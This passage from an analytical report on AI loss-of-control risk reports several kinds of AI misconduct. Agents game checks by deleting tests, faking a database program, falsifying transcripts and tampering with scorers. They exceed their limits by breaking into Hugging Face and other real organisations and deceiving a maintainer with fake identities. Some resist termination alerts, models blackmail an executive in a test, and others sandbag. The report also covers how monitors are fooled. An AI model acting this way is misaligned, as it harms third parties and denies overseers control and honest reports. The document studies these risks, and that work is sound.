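
The weakness of a model's effect on each person may matter less if it can approach many people. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour and could talk to only one person at a time, whereas copies of a model could hold thousands of conversations at once. Suppose a model needs only one employee anywhere to approve an account, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%.

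The obvious reply is that people who refuse may report the attempt. Let p be the chance that a person agrees and r the chance that someone who refuses raises an alarm that ends the campaign. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p)r).

If p is 1% and r is 10%, the model succeeds only about 9% of the time, however many people it can approach. If r is also 1%, it succeeds about 50% of the time. So a model with a tiny success rate could still do well if people hardly ever report it, and a much more persuasive one could fail if people usually report it.

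An alarm may not end the campaign. Employees at 300 companies might each dismiss the message as an ordinary scam, and no one may connect their reports. The model could also begin with harmless questions and make its real request only to people who seemed receptive. It would still need accounts to reach them, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks on messaging platforms to become stricter as AI improves.

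The argument from many attempts therefore works best for insiders scattered across many organisations. It also works for public opinion, because failing to change someone's mind about a policy rarely alarms anyone, although the discovery of a covert campaign could turn people against its cause. It works badly for overseers, who are few, know one another and can have the model retrained or shut down after a single failed attempt. In all three cases an analyst would need both p and r, but these experiments recorded how many people changed their minds, not how many would have told someone about the conversation.

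## Whether models use these abilities unasked

In most of the tests described so far, someone told the model what to do. In a power-seeking scenario nobody does, so each step also depends on the model's propensity to take it unasked. Researchers can study propensity by giving a model an opportunity to gain power and watching what it does, or by investigating incidents in which models went beyond their instructions. In 2026 these two kinds of evidence supported rather different conclusions.

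### An administrator's job with opportunities

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models a Linux computer to administer inside a sealed-off test environment. Each run was one conversation containing ten routine tasks, such as setting up remote login or finding the program that was slowing the machine down. The model had up to 25 turns per task, and in each turn it issued a command and wrote down its reasoning. It could see whether its work was passing automatic checks.

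They defined power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. One task asks for a new account that can only read log files. A model that created the account and also gave itself unlimited administrator rights would count as seeking power, but one that used extra rights because the task needed them would not.

Azarm and colleagues also varied the pressure on the models. The instructions contained a warning that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the checks, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both warnings, or neither. Each model did 100 tasks under each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800.

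A language model judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4% of the total. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.0% and GPT-5.2 at 1.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate partly reflects confusion, because the model could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started on them without instructions, guessing what they required.

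The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 1% of tasks when the threat was the only warning and 2% when there was no warning, a difference of only seven tasks. Difficulty had a clearer effect. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took models 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

The low overall rate depends heavily on what counts as power-seeking. During the runs, the models received a security alert with an order to abandon their work and an authentication code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. The study's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. If they had counted the refusals as power-seeking, Claude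 Opus 4.6 would have looked like the worst of the seven models. Its corrected rate was only the third highest.

There is a reasonable case for leaving them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message and that an attacker could have copied the code. The researchers had no way to send Claude models a system message mid-conversation. A model that obeyed every message claiming to be a security alert would be easy to sabotage. But someone who urgently needs to stop a model has the same problem whether it refuses from self-interest or from mistaken suspicion.

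The study has other weaknesses as evidence about power-seeking. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and ignore termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is reassuring about blatant cases but not subtle ones, and the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were also short, and a model could complete them by legitimate means. Carlsmith's example of the ten-minute coding task suggests that a model has little use for power in such short tasks.

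Some models' behaviour when they got stuck turned out to be more relevant to the events of that summer. GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to set up a server and then deleted the script that tested it. GPT-5 mini could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers needed to pass the tests. The study classed this as specification gaming, which means satisfying a check without doing the work, and did not count it as power-seeking.

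### Tests that supply a goal and a threat

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put models under far more pressure. It gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several models tried to blackmail him in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models hardly any other way to avoid replacement or protect their goal, whereas a model in *SysAdmin* could always just do its job.

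In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. On this view, the blackmail may be a form of role-play. When a threatened assistant in a story happens to discover a compromising secret, blackmail is the obvious next event, and a model trained on human writing may simply be continuing the story.

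One reply is that a blackmail message harms the executive who receives it even if the model was playing a part. Lynch and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real, which is hard to explain if it was only going along with an obvious fiction. Both replies have some force, but the blackmail rate is still a poor estimate of what a model would do in an ordinary job, because few jobs combine a plan to replace the model, a secret it can use as leverage and no other way to stop the plan.

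METR gave little weight to either kind of experiment when it assessed the leading AI companies' internal models in early 2026. It relied more on incidents, and found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR added in June that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The largest incident so far began about a week into July.

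### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a series of runs of ExploitGym, a cyber test, with tens of thousands of agents in separate environments. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

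Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed signs of one another in a shared software service, and that one set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

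Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they began several large projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the cheat would have worked. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked.

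The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few showed some restraint. One kept using its access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks". Another, quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. According to Axios, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

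Many agents also risked their own success for the group. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances on their own task, because the results would help others, and a few crashed their own runs this way. A model with a strong drive to preserve itself would be unlikely to do that. But this willingness also let the group reach milestones that, in the investigators' view, no agent could have reached alone. For example, the group learned about the scorer from agents that arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs ended.

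Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model that was most involved, and they relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The main facts are probably reliable because the messages themselves survive. The account of motives is less certain because it depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

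### Other incidents of 2026

An agent in one of AISI's cyber tests tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes AISI's account of how the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also wrote to people directly to try to get them to run harmful files. AISI said it had never before observed social engineering aimed at real people. A mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task had no legitimate solution.

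In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) summarises the cases. In two, involving Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, the misconfigured tests had open internet access and their targets coincided with real systems. In the third, the intended target had expired after 24 hours, and a research model broke into another computer. It stopped its attack once it identified the machine as unrelated to its challenge.

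These cases are weaker evidence of a propensity to overreach than the one at Hugging Face. A model told to attack a target may attack a real company that it mistakes for the target, which is dangerous but is not a decision to exceed its orders. How the model behaves after noticing the mistake is more informative. Google's Gemini also got into real systems during an outside evaluation, and in all three intrusions it stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

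### Which steps occurred

Several things that had been separate steps in a scenario have now happened outside a simulation, without anyone asking for them.

| Scenario step | What agents did | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Get into other people's computers | Entered Hugging Face and other real organisations (Wijk and colleagues, Bouke) | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| Obtain computers | Ran code on a cloud machine that someone else had rented (Wijk and colleagues) | Used it for internet access |
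| Coordinate with other copies | Shared tools and divided up work among hundreds of agents (Wijk and colleagues) | Coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts |
| Persuade or deceive people | Used fake identities on a software maintainer (Moody) | Someone challenged the code change in public |
| Hide from the developer | Faked some recorded commands in about 7% of transcripts (Wijk and colleagues) | Small tests, aimed at the automated scorer |
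| Copy itself and stay running | Not among the investigation's main findings | The attack lost most of its participants when many runs ended on 12 July |

The steps that occurred are largely those on which the models had scored well, such as finding flaws and moving through a network that had no security team. The steps that did not occur include installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running, both of which had proved difficult in replication tests. The agents were trying to raise a test score, and a permanent copy on someone else's server would have done little to help, so the absence of these steps doesn't show that the agents tried them and failed.

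Earlier tests had given a fair idea of the type of misbehaviour but not of its scale. METR had already caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often. *SysAdmin* had found that models misbehaved more on harder tasks and that OpenAI's models were the most inclined to game their checks. But every model in *SysAdmin* worked alone, so it could not have shown that hundreds of agents would organise themselves. The investigators did not expect this either. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had assumed a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers to their tasks.

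### Power-seeking, or cheating on a test

People who agree on the facts of the Hugging Face case disagree about what to call it. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that talk of rogue agents might be unnecessary. In the commenter's view, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. Moody also calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but concedes that it is hard to describe agents pressing one another to make sacrifices in any other terms.

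Cotra thinks the case is much more serious, though she gives this as her personal view, not METR's. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known cheat was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She writes that, compared with that, this incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She sees growth in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and time span of their unwanted goals, and their deceptiveness. She argues that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring, while people kept supplying computing power and handing over more work. She expected that within six months leading agents would be capable of starting such a deployment.

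The commenter's reading still describes power-seeking in the usual sense, because the agents sought access to Hugging Face to help with their task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But it does show that the power they wanted was narrow. They wanted to know how one scorer worked, and most of their interest in Hugging Face disappeared once the runs had ended and the search had turned up little of use.

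For an analyst, the important difference between agents is how long their aims last. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test is as dangerous to the server's owner as one with larger ambitions. But a scenario in which copies survive for a year requires agents that still want to survive after the task is over. Cotra says these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. Her forecast therefore depends on agents developing longer-lasting aims as well as better skills, and one incident can't show how quickly that will happen.

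The agents' aims do not seem to have been entirely short-lived. Some agents worked on general methods of cheating that would outlast their own runs, and many helped others at the expense of their own task. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed falsifying their transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators read the same transcripts and found faked entries in them. An agent that wanted to mislead them could have used the same technique.

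METR's June statement covered only what it knew at the time, and its later work does not establish whether the statement still holds. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether agents would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the investigation, along with how the behaviour arose in training. It is therefore still unknown whether the agents did not seek lasting power because they had no inclination to or because it would not have been useful in that situation.

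### Separating the agent from its surroundings

An incident requires both an agent that attempts something forbidden and an environment that lets it succeed. Bouke treats an agent's work as a series of attempts and assigns a chance to each part:

- a is the chance that, on a given attempt, the agent tries something outside its permitted scope;
- b is the chance that the environment lets such an action succeed;
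- g is the chance that the agent stops safely, by giving up or by asking a person.

The chance of a forbidden success on any one attempt is then a × b. If the task can't be done legitimately, nobody intervenes and the chances stay constant, the chance that the agent ever succeeds at something forbidden is

ab / (ab + g).

Suppose a is 10%, b is 50% and g is 5%. An agent with unlimited attempts then has a 50% chance of eventually escaping its limits. Better security that halves b lowers this chance to 33%. Raising g to 20% instead, perhaps by giving the agent an easy way to report that a task is impossible, lowers it to 20%. If g is zero, the agent is certain to escape eventually, provided it sometimes tries and a try can succeed. This may be why impossible tasks and persistent models were such a bad combination at OpenAI.

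Some evidence suggests that stopping matters. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for human review. The option to flag may have made the model less inclined to cheat as well as more likely to stop, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to g. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but a misconfiguration broke the abort command. The model tried to give up seven more times, and the incident ended up affecting something outside the permitted scope.

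Bouke also reviewed 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20, the agent's action had an effect outside its permitted scope. The other two were designed experiments, in which any effect had to stay inside the test environment. In 19 of the 22, a place that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet or another outside system. In 13, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help, and in at least six, the task was impossible within the rules.

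Companies usually write an incident report because something got through, and the many attempts that a firewall blocked may never appear in one. So 20 out of 22 is not a success rate for agents that try to break their limits, nor does it prove that weak security is the main cause. Bouke accepts that these reports reveal neither a nor b. The coding is also uncertain in places. When a second reader checked whether each task had been possible, the two readers agreed in only 55% of cases, mostly because the reports were vague.

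OpenAI's data on ExploitGym are more informative because they also cover tasks that caused no trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the board, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the ratio is so large that a propensity measured on solvable tasks, as in *SysAdmin*, could be badly misleading about behaviour on impossible ones.

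### Rebuilding the incidents

Another way to separate the causes is to recreate an incident and change one thing. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of harm by AI agents and built 108 offline replications, using a system of AI agents called ROGUE-AI. Each replication had a version with the hazard reported as the cause, and nearly all had a control without it. For example, in the replication of the deleted company database, running the software's tests overwrites the live data, while in the control the tests use a temporary database.

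Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. A rate near zero was expected without the hazard, because the controls were meant to make the harm impossible even for a reckless agent. Differences between the replicated incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This is strong evidence that the situation is important, at least among these five models.

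Most of this harm did not come from power-seeking, however. Of the 72 incidents that had caused harm in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent had typically missed an everyday danger while doing its assigned task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 runs when a note after each tool's output named the danger and its consequence. When the note was irrelevant, the five models tested caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs. Such warnings may do nothing to stop agents like those at Hugging Face, which already knew that they were outside their task and proceeded anyway.

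Wang and colleagues also recreated the first step of the Hugging Face case, in which agents start using a channel nobody had assigned them. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish because another agent had the key they needed. One line of a configuration file mentioned a message board. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it, the first about a minute after the run began. When the same line mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another test, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though the instructions forbade messaging other workers.

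This control is much more informative than the one for the database, because the agents could still have used the board. It suggests that a task that can't be finished and a visible channel are enough for agents to start coordinating, even without an advanced model or a long-term aim. The later steps were harder to produce. None of the agents that held a key opened the board, so no help arrived, and the researchers did not try to recreate the attack. They also failed to reproduce three incidents in which models had got out of evaluations, because nothing in the rebuilt task gave the agents a reason to try to access an outside machine. Either the original agents had a reason that the public reports left out, or the step is too rare to show up reliably in a few runs.

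A rare action by one agent can still matter if other agents follow. If one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, a test of 2,800 independent tasks, the size of *SysAdmin*, would have only about a 24% chance of catching at least one case, but a company running tens of thousands of agents should expect several. At OpenAI, participation in the board was close to zero when models used little reasoning and rose to about 7% at the highest setting, according to Bouke's reading of a chart in the company's report. Of the agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. No single propensity for GPT-5.6 Sol or its internal successor would describe both figures. An analyst building a fault tree would need one rate for agents that start such behaviour and another for agents that find it under way, each measured on tasks as hopeless as the ones that led to it at OpenAI.

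## How far a test result can be trusted

The rates in a fault tree come from tests, which can mislead about a model's abilities as easily as about its tendencies. A model may score zero because it lacks the ability, because it deliberately underperformed, or because its testers prompted it badly. It may score 100% because it has the ability or because it saw the answers in training. An analyst needs to know which explanation applies before comparing the score with what a scenario step requires.

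### Three kinds of validity

A test is valid to the extent that it supports the claim people draw from it. Uuk and colleagues assess three kinds of validity, following a 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. The experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which systems built on open-weight models tried to make running copies of themselves, can illustrate all three.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. In their replication experiment, Pan and colleagues counted a copy only if it answered requests, so a system couldn't pass just by moving files. The case for validity is stronger if the results agree with those of other tests of the same property and differ from those of tests of other properties. If the systems' replication scores simply followed their scores on ordinary server administration, the experiment might be measuring only general skill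 at server administration.

Content validity is how much of the property a test covers. The experiment covered copying, installing and starting a model, but not finding a computer or keeping the copy running while people searched for it.

External validity is whether a result would hold in other settings. Pan and colleagues prepared the target and nobody defended it, so success there is weak evidence that a model would succeed on a stranger's server.

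A test can do well on one kind of validity and badly on another. A written exam could include questions on every step of replication and still have poor construct validity, because knowing a command is different from carrying out 30 in a row.

### How Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies, found through existing surveys and through searches up to August 2025. Several studies bear on more than one of their eight properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs. For each pair, three authors independently scored each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and they used the majority score. They also recorded whether the study was evidence for or against the property.

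They then applied fixed rules to each pair:

- One "insufficient" score makes the study speculative, whatever it found.
- With no "insufficient" score and at least two "reasonable" ones, the study makes the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the direction of its evidence.
- Any other study makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

A property is highly plausible overall if at least one study is rated highly plausible and none is rated even weakly implausible. It is weakly plausible if that is the highest rating any study has and the evidence mostly supports plausibility. The same rules apply in reverse to implausibility. A property is speculative if all its studies are rated speculative or if the evidence conflicts, for example when about as many studies are rated weakly plausible as weakly implausible.

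The last column below shows how the result would change if stricter or more lenient raters had done the scoring.

| Property | Studies for / against | Judgement | Range, from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
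| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

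No study achieved high external validity. Individual raters gave 75 scores for it, and only two were "reasonable". The study by Phuong and colleagues (2025), in which models failed tests of situational awareness, was the only one to earn a "highly" rating in either direction.

### Reworking the replication rating

The rating for autonomous replication rests on two studies, Pan and colleagues' experiment and AISI's RepliBench. The raters' scores were as follows.

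| Study | Construct | Content | External | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Three "reasonable" | Two "caution", one "insufficient" | Three "caution" | For | Weakly plausible |
| RepliBench | Two "reasonable", one "caution" | Two "caution", one "insufficient" | Three "caution" | Against | Weakly implausible |

By majority, each study has one "reasonable" score and two "caution" scores. A "highly" rating needs at least two "reasonable" scores, so both studies are rated weak. One supports the property and the other contradicts it, so the property is rated speculative.

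The outcome depends on very few votes. One rater found the content validity of Pan and colleagues' experiment insufficient. If one more had agreed, the study would have counted as speculative and RepliBench would have been the best evidence. The property would then probably have been rated weakly implausible. The same change to RepliBench's scores would have made the property weakly plausible.

The rules also have no way to record that the two studies largely tested different steps, so the rules treat the studies as contradicting each other about a single property. The rules don't define "roughly equal" either. If raters gave Air and colleagues' 2026 experiment the same scores as Pan and colleagues' study, the count would be two to one, and the rules don't specify whether that is a conflict or a majority.

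Situational awareness has a similar problem. Apart from the speculative study, two studies are weakly plausible, two are weakly implausible and one is highly implausible. Uuk and colleagues count this as three against two and call the property weakly implausible. A reader who applied the rule about equal numbers literally could call it speculative.

### What the ratings are worth

The greatest strength of this method is that Uuk and colleagues published every rater's scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see what follows, as in the last few paragraphs. They describe the rules as a transparent procedure and not a validated instrument, since nobody has an independent standard to check them against.

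The scores are subjective, however. The raters were unanimous on 45 of the 75 majority scores. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This figure is low partly because 79% of individual ratings were "caution", which makes chance agreement likely. A measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. But with so many identical ratings, the scale does little to separate better studies from worse ones. The raters also had access to AI-generated lists of possible flaws, and no strict rule kept these lists separate from their own scoring, so their agreement may not have been fully independent.

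The evidence also predates the cyber results and incidents of 2026. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive findings. They point out that even this selection produced nothing stronger than "weakly plausible".

They use the labels to grade the quality and direction of the evidence, and state explicitly that "weakly plausible" is not a probability. A property could be almost certain to exist and still get that label if researchers had studied it only in artificial settings. The most dangerous properties may never get tests with high external validity, because nobody can responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it survives there. Since the labels aren't probabilities, an analyst can't enter them in a fault tree. Nobody knows how the eight properties combine, either. For example, a model may have to recognise a test before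 it can deliberately fail it, which would make sandbagging depend on situational awareness.

Still, the scores are useful for deciding what to improve. Five of the positive ratings, including the one for Pan and colleagues, had "reasonable" construct validity and needed one more "reasonable" score to reach "highly plausible". Covering more of the property would have raised them to that level, even in an artificial setting. A replication test, for example, could cover the whole path from obtaining the weights to surviving a search.

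### Why a score may be too low

A successful test shows that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks it. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats this asymmetry as a basic limit on all safety testing. The most common cause of a misleading failure is weak elicitation, and its effect can be large. In the persuasion experiments, letting a second model choose among draft replies raised a small model's effect on opinions by about half.

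Test results also depend on the rule for ending a run. Bouke found that most of the loss-of-control evaluations he reviewed recorded running out of budget as a failure. An agent that needed another hour then gets the same score as one that could never have succeeded, even though the first agent might complete a scenario step that has no deadline.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Researchers study it mainly by building models that do it and then trying to detect them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Better prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task did so consistently, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't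 prove that a model was. This is a serious flaw when the aim is to detect sandbagging, but a smaller one when the aim is to measure capability, because a model that needs only one demonstration is close to having the ability anyway.

Fine-tuning may not be the only way to recover an ability that a model hides. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Altering the models' internal signals while they ran recovered as much of the ability as fine-tuning did. But the alteration that worked on models trained to hide an ability did not work on models that were only told to hide it. It also recovered nothing when the hiding mechanism rerouted those signals every time the model ran.

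Detectors that read internal signals have a similar weakness. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), they vary between models and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another. All these experiments show how well testers can recover an ability that other people hid, but not how often models hide abilities by themselves or whether they would do it in the same way.

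Tests of a single agent can also underestimate what systems can do when deployed in large numbers. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case, since its investigators thought that no agent could have reached some of the milestones alone. One incident isn't enough to estimate how large this error usually is, and the effect probably depends on whether the agents can communicate.

### Models that recognise a test

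Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can raise or lower a score. On a capability test, the model might lower its score by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or raise it by looking for the answer key. On a propensity test, it might behave well because someone is watching, or misbehave because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 12 models can recognise tests, using 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed meant to get a task done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

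Each model's result is the chance that it scores a random test transcript above a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

Measured awareness also depends on the questions used to elicit it. In an earlier study, Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues picked the best questions for each model separately, scores rose by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Scores also depended on which model wrote the transcripts of real conversations, which explained about 11% of the variation. Every model tended to rate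 transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

These results are hard to reconcile with the "weakly implausible" rating for situational awareness, but that rating covers much more than recognising tests. It was based on six studies, including Needham and colleagues'. All three raters found that study's construct validity insufficient, because a model might recognise a public benchmark from its training data without understanding its own situation. The objection is fair if the question is whether models understand their own situation, but it matters less to a tester, because the result is in doubt however the model recognised the test.

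Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore also counts how often models mention unprompted that they are being tested. This rate varies widely. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests, but warns that models may be aware of being tested without writing it down.

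Whether awareness changes behaviour is a separate question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that a model can register the difference internally and act the same either way. It proposes measuring the gap directly, as

gap = |S₁ − S₂|,

where S₁ and S₂ are a model's scores on the same safety measure in two matched contexts, one of which looks more like a test. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests that looked like a test and 80% of matching requests that looked real, the gap would be 15 percentage points. Harmless requests serve as a control, since the gap there should be close to zero.

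The behavioural effects of evaluation awareness that Anthropic has reported so far are modest, the word it used for Claude Opus 4.8, though it considers the trend worth watching. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, with limited effects on other tests, according to the passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar result, including limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. These results are mildly reassuring for power-seeking scenarios. But Zvi adds that the suppression worked better on awareness the model put into words than on awareness it did not express, so the experiments may understate the effect.

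Others have treated the problem as more serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often remarked that it was being tested. Testers can't resolve such doubts by watching how a model behaves during the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that reacts to superficial features of test prompts and one that behaves well strategically can look identical until testers compare their behaviour outside the test.

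### Why a score may be too high

A model may have seen the test questions, or close variants of them, during training. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks when it trained GPT-4, and cite a study in which many leading models showed signs of having memorised test data. Neither finding shows how much memorisation raises scores, and the effect probably varies a lot between tests. The effect should be smallest for tests that generate new problems on each run.

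Cheating can have a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon was more than 20 times as long when METR counted cheating runs as successes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined AutoLab, a benchmark for AI agents, and found 24 tasks with shortcuts that could earn points without the intended skill. In 19 of them, the shortcut came from information left where the agent could find it or from a fault in the scoring process. Several agents solved such tasks without using the shortcuts, so the presence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a particular score is too high. But readers can't tell from the score alone which agents used one.

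Tests are also easier without defenders. AISI's cyber ranges have none, so they can't show how much a security team would lower a model's success rate. An analyst who needs this figure has to guess, and the guess could easily matter more than the difference between two models' scores.

Tests also tend to use tidier tasks than real work does. The best available estimate of this effect comes from Naam's comparison, in which the tasks that models completed reliably inside OpenAI were about a fifteenth as long as the time horizon METR measured for a rival's model, though tidiness explains only part of that gap. In safety tests, a tidy task can be an obviously harmful request. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) suggests that agents may instead contribute to a loss of control through mundane changes to procedures, which are harder for a model to recognise as unsafe.

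These errors don't cancel out neatly. A score on The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, understates what the model could do with a larger budget and probably overstates its chances against a guarded company. An analyst has to correct for both errors without a measurement of how large either one is.

### What public benchmarks leave out

A long list of test scores can make it hard to notice that an ability was never tested. Prandi and colleagues checked 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks against the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the questions, after comparing its labels with those of human experts on 597 questions.

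| Item on the Code's list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Pursuing goals, harmful resistance or power-seeking | 15 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
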